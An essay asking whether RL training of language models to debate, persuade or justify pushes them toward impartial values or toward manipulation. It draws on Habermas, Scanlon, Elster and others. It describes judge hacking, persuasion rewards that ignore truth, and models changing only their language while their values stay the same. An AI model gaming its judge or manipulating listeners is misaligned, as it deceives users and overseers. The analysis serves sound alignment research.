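# Does training AI models to justify and persuade push them toward impartial values?

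## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies and academic groups now train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to argue. Some reward a model for winning debates or changing what a listener believes. Others reward it for writing good arguments or finding wording that people on opposite sides will accept. Philosophers have long disagreed about how such practice affects people. Some, drawing on Jürgen Habermas and T. M. Scanlon, expect anyone who must justify conduct to people with different interests to come to rely on principles all of them could accept. Others expect practice at persuasion to make people better at influencing their audience. Researchers can measure a model before and after training, and can change the reward while holding the rest fixed, so they can now test part of this disagreement by experiment.

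### Impartiality and the role-swap test

Suppose a tenant leaves a flat after four years, and the landlord keeps £600 of her deposit to repaint a scuffed and faded living room. The lease excuses fair wear and tear. The tenant describes the dispute to a chatbot and asks who is right. That evening, the landlord gives it the same facts and asks the same question. If the chatbot tells her that she should get the money back and tells him that he may keep it, at least one of the answers is wrong. We can tell this without knowing any housing law, because only the person asking has changed.

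Being impartial means giving no one's interests extra weight because of who they are. An impartial verdict on the deposit stays the same when the parties swap places. The role-swap test checks for this by presenting the same dispute from each party's side and comparing the verdicts. The idea dates back at least to 1759, when Adam Smith wrote that we must view a conflict of interests "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Impartiality*, 2002).

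*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tests models on 1,000 pairs of stories from an existing benchmark. The benchmark takes its conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers judge who was at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother gives her own account of the same evening. The model must label each narrator "at fault" or "not at fault", and it fails the pair if it labels both "not at fault". This failure is the moral form of sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear.

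The scoring is a little rough. It allows only two labels, so a model that consistently held that nobody did wrong would fail. (Forum users had blamed one party in every pair, which makes this reading less likely but doesn't rule it out.) The scoring would also miss a model that blamed both narrators. And the two stories never match perfectly. The mother, for example, calls her evening out "much-needed", which is a small piece of evidence in her favour. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that changes the narrator's point of view, keeps the conflict constant, and allows the verdict that no one is at fault. It also compares the rate of changed verdicts with a noise floor. A baseline like this is needed because a model draws its answers partly at random and may change its verdict even when the story stays the same.

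Passing the test does not prove much on its own. A chatbot that always sided with landlords would pass, because it would give the tenant and the landlord the same verdict. To catch that bias, a tester needs cases in which the landlord is plainly in the wrong. The philosopher Bernard Gert defines impartiality as limited to a particular respect and a particular group. A person is impartial in that respect when their actions don't depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer. A professor can be impartial among job candidates while favouring her own children over everyone else's. An impartial verdict can also be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father tosses a coin to decide which son gets an heirloom he has already promised to one of them.

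### Two senses of impartiality

Moral philosophers have two main ways of spelling out equal concern for everyone, and the two sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about what to do. Utilitarians add up gains and losses, count each person's equally, and choose the option with the largest total. Contractualists ask whether an act fits principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that in Scanlon's version, objections have to come from individuals, each speaking for themselves, so many small complaints cannot be added together to outweigh one large one.

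A case from Derek Parfit shows the difference. Someone called Blue faces 100 days of pain, and eleven other people face 10 days each. A doctor can treat either Blue or all the others. The utilitarian treats the others, because that prevents 110 days of pain instead of 100. The contractualist compares complaints one person at a time and treats Blue, because 100 days of pain is worse than 10. The contractualist would still treat Blue if there were a million others.

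Both answers are impartial. If Blue swaps places with one of the others, each method gives the same verdict about whoever now faces the 100 days. The role-swap test therefore cannot distinguish a contractualist judge from a utilitarian one, and a model that became more consistent under the test might be moving toward either. The philosophical argument about justification points to the contractualist kind of impartiality, because someone who has to justify a decision to Blue in person cannot do so by reporting that the total came out higher.

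The contractualist answer is not obviously the better one. Parfit also asks what happens if everyone, Blue included, faces 100 days, and the doctor can either spare Blue all of them or spare every person 10. Comparing complaints one at a time seems to favour Blue again, and Parfit thought that conclusion clearly false. Some contractualists respond by dropping the ban on pooling complaints, while others accept the result.

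The two views also differ on everyday favouritism. A strict utilitarian must not feed her own children first if hungrier strangers would gain more from the food. A contractualist can allow it if everyone could accept a rule letting parents put their own children first. So a model that approves of a mother favouring her son has not shown partiality, but it would if it condemned another mother in the same position for doing the same.

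Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, put a version of the contrast into a formula. They propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach, and they score an arrangement *x* by multiplying together what each of the *N* parties gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(x), for i = 1 to N

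Suppose one settlement gives two parties gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first scores higher if we add the gains (10 to 8), but the second scores higher if we multiply them (16 to 9). Multiplying also gives a score of zero to any settlement that leaves either party with no gain. The product measures mutual benefit, which is close to Scanlon's test but not the same. Levine and colleagues list reasonable rejection and simple aggregate benefit as alternative standards.

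### Justification, persuasion and manipulation

The tenant could try to get her £600 back in several ways. She could write to the landlord that paint fades over four years whoever lives in the flat, and that she would accept the same rule if she were the landlord. This is justification, which means offering reasons meant to show others that an action or claim is acceptable. She could point out, truthfully, that a formal dispute would take more of his time than the money is worth. This is persuasion, which covers any communication that changes what someone believes or does. It gives him a reason to pay but no reason to think that he ought to. Or she could falsely tell him that the neighbours all call him a cheat. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting weakness instead of giving reasons the listener could check and endorse.

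Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each handles some cases badly. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the target almost always notices them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates patients by choosing to tell them that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first.

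Researchers who train models need a list of strategies to count. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 strategies and classes 11 of them as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, for example through false information, misrepresentation and false promises. The other seven are coercive, and include threats, social punishment and posing as an authority. Philosophers usually distinguish coercion from manipulation, so a count like this covers somewhat more than what they call manipulation.

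### How a judge's verdict changes a model

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts these parameters in a loop, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The trainers take prompts of the kind the model should handle, have it generate a batch of answers, and score them. An algorithm then shifts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model.

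The scores come from a judge. This may be a person, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a general language model instructed to pick a winner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as judge and samples its verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes go to one debater, that debater's reward is 0.75 and the opponent's is 0.25.

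An answer's raw score matters less than how it compares with the rest of its batch. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), for example, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage. Suppose a model drafts four letters for the tenant and the judge's votes give them 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The best letter's advantage is +0.33, because the other three average about 0.42. The worst letter's is −0.33, and the middle two have an advantage of zero, so they don't affect the update. The update makes wording like the best letter's more likely and wording like the worst letter's less likely.

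This calculation does not include fairness or truth, which affect the model only as far as they affect the judge. If the judge favors long answers, training makes the model's answers longer. A model can earn a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called judge hacking. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge was frozen, meaning it never learned from its mistakes. It also saw only the debaters' visible replies, not the private reasoning they wrote beforehand.

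### Four things a trainer can reward

Winning a debate is the most adversarial of the four. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, one copy of the model solves a mathematics problem, another attacks the solution, and each gains whatever share of the votes the other loses. An opponent therefore has a strong incentive to point out special pleading. But the reward depends only on the judge, so neither debater needs to offer anything the other could accept.

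A trainer can instead reward a shift in an audience's belief. Wei and colleagues have a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while a second model plays a juror and reports after each message how likely it is to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting one. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.6 earns 0.5 whether or not the accused committed the crime.

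Rewarding good argument means judging a model's arguments by a standard of quality rather than by whether they win over a listener. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give a model moral dilemmas from classic novels and have it write several competing arguments about each. The same model then compares the arguments in pairs for logic, rhetoric, response to the other side and overall quality. Its preference on overall quality determines the reward.

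Of the four, only agreement across a divide makes the score depend on the consent of opposed parties. A trainer might have a model draft settlements of the deposit quarrel and ask landlords and tenants to rate them. If the reward is the average rating, a draft that landlords love can score well even if tenants detest it, which can't happen if the reward is the lower of the two groups' ratings. This choice resembles the one between adding up the parties' gains and looking at each party's complaint.

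### Three links between arguing and acting

Suppose that someone claims that training of this kind makes models impartial. The claim needs three separate things to be true.

The argument link is the claim that training rewards impartial arguments, so that a model comes to rely more on reasons every party could accept. Researchers can check it by reading what the model writes and seeing which arguments score highly. The judgement link is the claim that the model's own judgements, meaning the verdicts it gives when nobody has assigned it a side, become impartial. The role-swap test is the natural way to check this, preferably on disputes unlike those in training. The conduct link is the claim that the model acts on those judgements when its task is more than answering a question.

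Evidence for the argument link is not evidence for the other two links. A capable barrister can argue for either the landlord or the tenant in a dispute over a deposit, appealing each time to a rule that any reasonable person would accept, without having a view on who should get the money. Training could give a model the same skill, and it would then write fair-sounding letters in support of opposite verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues began from the premise that arguing well makes judging well more likely, but they also named the risk that training selects for how arguments sound.

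A model can also fail to act on its judgement. Suppose a letting agency, whose fees come from landlords, uses a model to handle deposits. When asked in the abstract, the model may classify four years of fading as fair wear and tear. Only a test of its actions can show whether it then returns the tenant's £600 when it has the landlord's invoice and the agency's instructions to keep clients happy.

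## Why having to justify oneself might favour impartial principles

The tenant who told her landlord that paint fades whoever lives in the flat had a selfish reason for writing, which was to get her £600 back. But the rule she gave him would also bind her if she ever let out a flat. Several thinkers have argued that having to justify oneself generally pushes people towards such impartial principles. Habermas attributed this to the rules of argument, and Scanlon to a wish to live with others on terms they can accept. David Hume and, more than two centuries later, Peter Singer attributed it to what happens when people make moral claims in front of an audience. The social theorist Jon Elster's explanation assumes only that people are selfish and fear looking like hypocrites, and it is the easiest to apply to a machine.

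### What a speaker takes for granted by arguing

In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) starts from the premise that people in modern societies no longer share a religion or way of life that could settle their disputes, yet still argue about right and wrong as if the disputes had answers. They do still share the practice of arguing, so he tries to derive a moral principle from it.

Under Habermas's discourse principle, (D), no one can claim that a norm is valid unless everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in practical discourse, meaning a serious and open argument about what people should do. The principle of universalisation, (U), provides the test for particular norms that (D) lacks. Under (U), a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed it.

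A landlord might propose the norm that departing tenants should pay for faded paint. Under (U), he has to consider what would follow if all landlords charged for it, including for tenants who need the deposit back to rent their next flat, and whether everyone affected, himself included, could accept those consequences. Kant thought a person could run such a test alone, by asking whether he could will his own rule as a universal law. Habermas thinks this worked only while people could assume that others lived and thought much as they did, and that those affected now have to speak for themselves.

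(D) also requires an agreement, which people reach because the reasons convince them. If the landlord and the tenant split the £600 because each calculates that a longer fight would cost more, they have instead made what Habermas calls a contract, in which each party looks to his own advantage. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas and whose essay appears in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990), adds that two parties can strike an effective bargain at the expense of a third, as the mafia does. If a landlord and a decorator agree on an inflated invoice and send it to the tenant, both have consented, but discourse ethics forbids the deal because the tenant hasn't.

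Habermas defends (U) on the grounds that people who argue in earnest already assume four things: no one with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has the same chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and no one is under pressure, so only the better reasons decide whether people agree. If all four held, a reason that served only landlords would not win agreement, because tenants would be taking part and would be free to answer and reject it. Only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests would remain.

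Anyone who denies these assumptions while arguing commits what philosophers call a performative self-contradiction. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines this as a clash between the content of a claim and something the speaker must presuppose for the act of claiming to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves could be true, so the sentence isn't an ordinary logical contradiction. But anyone who asserts the first half presents himself as believing it, and the second half takes that back. Apel's moral example is a speaker who asserts, as a truth, that he need not recognise every possible participant in the argument as having equal rights. By calling this true, he invites anyone to check it, while telling some of them that their checks don't count.

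Apel thought this gave ethics a final foundation. Attempts to prove a first principle usually end in an infinite regress, a circle or a dogma, but nobody can dispute the principle behind argument without relying on it. Habermas claimed less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the contradiction test to identify the rules of argument but denied that any moral norm follows directly from them.

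The step from those rules to (U) is the weak point. According to the encyclopedia, none of Habermas's critics think he derived (U) logically, and perhaps one of his followers does. He later presented it as an inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that the derivation has to assume universal respect and equal reciprocity from the start. If she is right, arguing leads people to impartial principles only when they already hold some.

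There is also a gap between what people concede in an argument and what they do. The landlord could let the tenant speak, say only what he believes, concede that she is right, and still keep the money. Habermas accepts this. He writes that the rules of argument are duties people have as arguers, and have no immediate effect on what they do outside the discussion. Apel tried to close the gap. In Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he replies that anyone who asks whether the rules bind him outside the discussion has started another discussion, and that people have no other way to settle whether a disputed claim is justified. That is a good answer to a sceptic who asks, but it doesn't apply to a landlord who never asks. So discourse ethics gives some support to the argument link and, by Habermas's own account, very little to the conduct link.

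### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's theory does include a reason to act. In his 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, quoted by the philosopher Joshua Cohen, Scanlon calls an act wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". A principle here is a statement about which reasons are good enough for acting a certain way in certain conditions. One example is the principle that a landlord may keep part of a deposit to cover ordinary fading.

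To test that principle, we first ask what objections a person in the tenant's position would have to it. She would lose £600 over something she could not have prevented. We then ask what objections someone in the landlord's position would have to the opposite principle. He would have to pay for the repainting, though he can plan for that and spread the cost over several years of rent. Finally, we weigh the two sets of objections. Hers seem sufficient to reject the principle even given his, so he may not keep the money.

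In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls this last step interactive and uses it to distinguish his view from that of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. For Gaus, each person must have sufficient reason, by his own standards, to prefer a principle to having no principle at all. So one person who doesn't care about certain others, or thinks them undeserving, can veto a duty to help them. Scanlon's test weighs that person's indifference against the others' need, and the need usually outweighs it.

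In 1982, Scanlon held that the reason to act comes from a desire he thought most people have, the desire to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds those others could not reasonably reject. He suggested that moral education shapes this desire, partly by teaching people which justifications others will in fact accept. This closely resembles training an AI model on a judge's verdicts. Scanlon later stopped treating desires as a source of reasons, and he now claims that people have good reason to accept a way of living together based on standards that everyone's reasons can support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with bargaining. A bargainer tries to get as much as possible for himself, while a contractualist pursues his interests in ways he can justify to people who have interests of their own.

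Robert Adams (2001) points out a logical difficulty with the test in *Scanlon's Contractualism*. Two complete sets of moral principles might both be reasonable. If so, anyone who adopts one reasonably rejects the other, which means that no set is beyond reasonable rejection and the test forbids nothing. Scanlon can answer part of this by granting that the facts about reasons may not settle every case, so that some moral questions have no definite answer. The test then still works where one side's complaint is plainly weaker, but two models could both reason as Scanlon recommends and give different verdicts on a close case.

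The interactive step has another consequence, which Scanlon treats as a serious problem. The complaint of someone in desperate need nearly always outweighs a comfortable person's complaint about giving up money. Elizabeth Ashford concluded that the theory requires an extremely demanding principle of aid. Evidence that training had pushed a model towards Scanlon's principles should therefore include more than equal treatment of landlord and tenant. The model's answers should also require well-off people to give more than most of its judges would like.

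### Speaking so that an audience can agree

A landlord who calls someone "my worst tenant" is speaking from his own position, and nobody else has to share his feeling. If he calls her dishonest, he expects his listeners to disapprove of her too. Hume drew this distinction in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The landlord's losses don't affect his listeners as they affect him, so to win their agreement he must set aside his own position and judge her from one they can all take up. For Hume, that means considering how a person's character affects the people around them. He compared this to the way we judge an object's size by allowing for the fact that it looks smaller from far away.

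In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer imagines a group whose members have to justify their conduct to one another. "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy the others, so members must offer reasons that would hold whoever benefited. In learning to do this, they learn that their own interests count for no more than anyone else's from the group's point of view. They can then ask why their group's interests should count for more than another group's, and "because it is ours" fails for the same reason as "because it benefits me". Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go. He thinks it leads to equal consideration for the interests of all beings that have interests, including animals. Singer is a utilitarian, so his kind of impartiality differs from Scanlon's.

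The second stage of the argument is less secure than the first. Group members who object to "because it is mine" may welcome "because it is ours". A speaker who addresses only a landlords' association never has to answer anyone who would object. People can also stop short of full impartiality by adopting the principle that everyone should put their own group first. This principle treats all groups alike, so a judge who applied it evenly could pass the role-swap test.

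Singer's answer is that people dislike finding that their beliefs conflict, and public debate keeps exposing the conflicts. He drew on Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American race relations, which described white Americans who professed equality in general but denied it to their Black neighbours. The discomfort was real, but people can also relieve it by inventing a difference between the groups, and many did. Changing only what one says is quicker still. Hume had already remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that people learn to correct their sentiments, or at least their language where the sentiments are too stubborn to change. A model that learned to correct only its language would satisfy the audience as well as one that had changed its values.

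### Hypocrites with a reputation to keep

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) rebuilds the case for public debate from two premises. The first is that a speaker in a political debate can't argue for a policy solely on the grounds that it is good for him, because by arguing at all he has given up that kind of reason. This holds even if his sentiments never change. The second is that a person who keeps praising the common good will in time come to care about it, much as Blaise Pascal expected unbelievers who went through the motions of faith to end up believing. Elster was wary of the second premise. People may bring their beliefs into line with their words simply to relieve the discomfort of a mismatch, and he didn't count that as being moved by reason.

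The first premise can provide some support without the second. Elster (2000) wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, a study of eighteenth-century constitution makers. In *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele explains that a selfish speaker needs to win over listeners who have no stake in the matter, so he looks for an impartial equivalent of his interest, meaning a general principle that happens to favour him.

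If a speaker could always find a principle that gave him exactly what he wanted, hypocrisy would change only the language of politics. *Alchemies of the Mind* (Elster, 1997) describes two constraints that make this difficult. One is the consistency constraint, which arises because a speaker is worse off if others see him justify himself inconsistently. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute would gain £600 from the principle "whoever uses a thing pays for the wear", but he also leases a van and would owe £900 under the same principle when he returns it. If nobody compares the two disputes, he can assert the principle in one and deny it in the other. If the leasing company can quote his letter to the tenant, he does better to give up the £600 than to owe the £900.

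The imperfection constraint arises because a justification that is too blatantly self-serving is less persuasive. Suppose the landlord proposes that tenants pay for faded living rooms and landlords pay for faded hallways, and his flat has no hallway. Everyone can see why he likes the rule. He would be more believable if he proposed that an independent inspector decide what counts as wear, but the inspector would sometimes rule against him. The constraint therefore forces a selfish speaker to propose a principle that doesn't fit his interests perfectly, and other people can benefit where it doesn't.

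Listeners have a reason to enforce consistency. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025) argues that norms against hypocrisy increase the penalty for falsely signalling commitment to a social norm. Damele reports Elster's related point that consistency is the outward form of truthfulness. An audience can't directly observe whether a speaker means what he says, so it checks whether he says the same thing next time.

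Elster also supplied the best evidence against his own mechanism. He put the number of plausible-sounding principles that people can cite in a wage dispute "well into three figures", and thought that only an unlucky or inept group would fail to find one that justified a bigger share. Groups can choose among factual claims about as freely as among principles. As Elster had noted in 1986, there are usually several ways to serve the common good, and each gives some group an extra benefit. The group then adopts a theory of how the economy works that makes its preferred arrangement look like the only way to serve the common good. Its members may sincerely believe the theory, in which case nobody can expose them as lying.

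One reply is that having many principles to choose from helps a speaker only once, because after he picks one in public, he has to stick to it when his circumstances change. This reply is convincing for a politician who argues before the same voters for decades, on matters where he sometimes gains and sometimes loses. It is much weaker for someone who argues a single case and leaves.

Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, asks how a reason that a speaker uses purely as an instrument could command anyone's respect. Hypocrites gain by citing fairness only if some of the audience respond to fairness, so the mechanism can't explain how those listeners came to be impartial. Eriksen also warns against treating a match between principle and interest as proof of bad faith, since people often believe principles that suit them. The tenant, for example, is right about the paint and would also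 gain £600. An audience that marked her down because she would gain would be penalising a true and sincere argument.

### Ideal acceptance and a judge's vote

Habermas's (D) concerns what people could accept in a free discussion, and Scanlon's test concerns what they could reasonably reject. A trainer instead rewards an argument because a particular judge accepted it on a particular occasion. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) warns that consent is "merely factual" unless each person is free to say yes or no. Scanlon goes further and now regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on the reasons people have. A tired or misinformed judge may accept a principle that he has excellent reason to reject.

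Actual verdicts could still be useful evidence about ideal ones. If a judge tends to prefer arguments that would survive an open discussion, training on the judge's votes will favour those arguments, even if many individual votes are mistaken. But suppose the judge votes for a fair letter 60% of the time and for a slick, misleading letter 70% of the time. Training will push the model towards the misleading letter, even if the judge would always reject it after spending an hour with the documents.

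People outside the audience affect the score only if the judge cares about them. The same problem arises in Habermas's theory, because no actual discussion can include everyone whom a norm affects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he therefore has to let participants speak on behalf of absent people, including the unborn, by imagining their points of view. Critics reply that a conversation in which two people imagine everyone else has little advantage over one person thinking alone. A model could also speak for absent people, and might do it well, but a reward that comes only from those present doesn't encourage it to. The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for a discussion group to endorse, learns from the preferences of the people in the groups, so a draft could please them all by putting the burden on people outside the group.

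Some beings would be left out of the discussion even if every human could take part. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to one another, and Politika gives torturing an animal for pleasure as an example of a wrong that the theory doesn't cover. Singer's wider circle includes animals, but they can't take part in the discussion, so their protection depends on somebody else's concern.

A speaker can also follow every visible rule of argument without caring about anyone. A model may let its opponent finish, answer each point politely and make no threats, but a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it means what it says, which is the third of Habermas's assumptions. A trainer who assigns the sides in a debate openly drops that assumption, because the model must defend its side whatever it would conclude on its own. Discourse ethics therefore makes no direct prediction about such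 debates. In Habermas's terms they are strategic action, in which each speaker treats the judge as a means to winning or an obstacle to it.

### When the arguments would apply to a trained model

Any push toward impartial principles depends first on the judge preferring reasons that all the parties could accept over equally fluent reasons that favour one of them. Eriksen's point applies here, because a model can win by citing fairness only if the judge already responds to fairness. Training could pass a judge's impartiality on to the model, but it would probably not make the model impartial if the judge wasn't.

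The people a proposal would harm need a real chance to refuse it, either in person or through a representative whose reward depends on serving them well. Otherwise the model may learn to strike what Apel calls a mafia bargain, which satisfies the parties to it while harming others, and a judge drawn from those parties would mark it as a success.

Elster's consistency constraint requires listeners who remember what a speaker argued before and compare it with what the speaker argues now, and many training set-ups leave this out. A judge that scores one debate at a time has no record of what the model argued in the others. The model can argue to one judge that the user pays for wear and to the next that the owner does, and get full scores from both. Training can strengthen one argument for landlords and the opposite argument for tenants, even though the same parameters produce both, because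 the prompt states which party the model represents. To apply the constraint, a trainer would have to show the judge both arguments and lower the reward when they rest on incompatible principles.

The imperfection constraint also needs some adjustment. A human audience becomes suspicious when a principle fits the speaker's interest too neatly. But a judge who knows that the model was told to represent the landlord expects everything it says to favour the landlord, and learns little from the fit. The trainer could instead have the model commit to a principle before telling it which side it will take. The model would then have to argue from that principle even if it turned out to be inconvenient, as the landlord does when he returns his van.

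Even if all these conditions held, they would mainly secure the argument link. The effect would reach the model's own verdicts and conduct only if something like Elster's psychological premise were also true, so that a model rewarded for impartial talk came to judge and act impartially. In people, this may happen partly because pretending takes effort. Elster quotes Somerset Maugham's remark that hypocrisy is a full-time occupation. Nobody has shown that pretending is similarly hard for a language model.

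In a footnote to *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster sketched an experiment that could be adapted to test models. He would offer people several maxims of fairness and see whether they chose one that fitted their interest perfectly or only moderately. To find out whether they were deceiving themselves or merely others, he would tell them that nobody would learn who had chosen which maxim. A researcher could give a model the same choice before and after training, with a stake in the outcome and no sign that anyone was judging it. If only the trained model rejected the maxim that fitted its interest perfectly, it would have kept to the imperfection constraint without an audience to enforce it.

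## Why rewarding persuasion might favour manipulation

Elster's hypocrite behaves better than he would like because his listeners remember what he said last time and distrust a principle that suits him too well. If listeners forget or can't check, that pressure disappears. A speaker who gains only by changing minds will then use whatever works, and a lie about the tenant may work more easily than a fair principle.

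### Seeking agreement and seeking an effect

Habermas distinguishes two ways people get others to cooperate. In communicative action, they reach a shared view that what they are doing is reasonable. In strategic action, each pursues his own goal by appealing to the other's hopes and fears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference lies in why the other person cooperates. A landlord who returns the £600 because he fears a bad review has responded to strategic action, while one who returns it because he now agrees that fading is ordinary wear has responded to communicative action.

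Communicative speakers also imply that what they say is true, that it is appropriate and that they mean it, and they take on an obligation to give reasons if someone challenges any of this. So the tenant has to be prepared to lose the argument, and if the landlord produces dated photographs of a burn she left on the wall, she should drop that part of her claim.

A reward for changed belief has no place for this. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model to move a second model toward a given claim. The speaker's prompt includes the true state of affairs. The speaker writes a message, the listener picks a stance, and the speaker's reward is

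r = v(a) − v̂(μ₀)

Here v(a) is the score for the listener's final stance *a*, and v̂(μ₀) is the score the speaker could expect from the listener's starting beliefs. The score rises as the listener moves toward the target claim and, like the reward for Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, doesn't depend on the truth. A speaker that admitted the claim was false would therefore tend to lose reward. This makes the set-up strategic in Habermas's sense, whatever the model intends. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies his terms to language models in the same functional way, without assuming they have the mental states he ascribes to people.

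*Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding* objects that someone who seeks consensus also has a goal and must choose suitable means to reach it. That seems right, and it suggests that a trainer could reward consensus instead. But a score normally records whether people agreed, not why, so a model could still score well by wearing them down, which Habermas wouldn't count as agreement.

Strategic speech can be honest. Cheng and You draw on Bayesian persuasion, in which a speaker chooses what evidence the listener will see and commits to that choice openly. Suppose that of 100 deposit disputes, 30 involve real damage and 70 involve only fading. An adjudicator sides with the landlord only if the chance of damage is at least 50%, so if she knows only the overall rate, she never does. A perfect survey would win the landlords 30 cases. But suppose they commission a cruder one, which reports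 damage in all 30 real cases and in 30 of the other 70. A report of damage now means a 50% chance of damage, so the adjudicator, who knows exactly how often the survey is wrong, awards the landlords 60 cases. Nobody has lied to her, but 30 tenants lose money they were owed, and she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as with no survey.

A speaker who wants to help can sometimes do so better by saying something false. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) simulated speakers whose goal was to improve listeners' decisions. They passed on useful information, but they also made exaggerated and false statements, which improved listeners' choices while making their beliefs less accurate. Rewarding a health chatbot only for getting patients to take their tablets could have the same result.

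Language typical of communicative action can also serve a strategic purpose. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models, including GPT-3.5, reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every reply contained language that a classifier read as expressing trust, often an opening like the paper's title. Among human comments that had actually changed the poster's mind, trust was the second rarest of nine such features. Crowdworkers still judged the model's reply more likely to succeed in 83% of comparisons, although they were guessing what would change someone else's mind. It is easy to tell someone that you understand them, and hard for them to check whether you do.

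### Biased speakers and vigilant listeners

Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, which includes both producing reasons to convince others and evaluating the reasons others produce. This would explain why people mostly use reasoning to find support for what they already think. That tendency would be odd if reasoning were meant to help a person reach better beliefs, as many philosophers and psychologists have thought.

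Their theory begins with a conflict of interest. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that the speaker therefore does best to choose the message most likely to produce that effect, whether it is true or false. If speakers misled people too often, listeners would stop paying attention and communication would break down. Sperber and colleagues argue that people avoid this through epistemic vigilance. They adjust their trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill, and check new claims against what they already believe.

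Vigilance also makes it harder for an honest speaker to convince people of surprising news. The speaker can overcome this with an argument that starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that accepting the conclusion fits those premises better than rejecting it. The tenant does this when she writes that paint fades no matter who lives in the flat, because the landlord can see the point without trusting her.

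Mercier and Sperber predict that people will search for arguments in a biased way, since someone trying to convince others needs support for her own side. They expect people to evaluate other people's arguments more fairly, at least when they have nothing to defend. One of the experiments they cite used a logic puzzle that only about 10% of people normally solve, in which the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule stated a negative stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half chose correctly. In every other condition, fewer than 20% did. People apparently could look for counterexamples, but mostly did so when they wanted the rule to be false. (Groups that argue over such puzzles also do far better than individuals.)

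People don't always evaluate arguments fairly, though. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with almost identical methods, and rated the one that contradicted their view as much worse. Mercier and Sperber say that these readers were producing counterarguments, although the experimenters had asked them to evaluate the studies. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can reclassify any unfair evaluation as producing arguments.

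Other critics accept that reasoning may have begun as a way to argue but think people have since adapted it to private reflection and planning. Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories. Neither point matters much for training, because a trainer who rewards a model for winning an assigned side directly trains it to argue with bias, however human reasoning evolved. The more important question is whether listeners' vigilance can keep such a model honest.

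Some psychologists have doubted that people are vigilant by default. In one experiment, participants read made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if they believed first and checked afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. The effect disappeared in later experiments that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". On this view, people are vigilant in the way pedestrians are, who can walk through a crowd without fear because everyone is partly watching everyone else.

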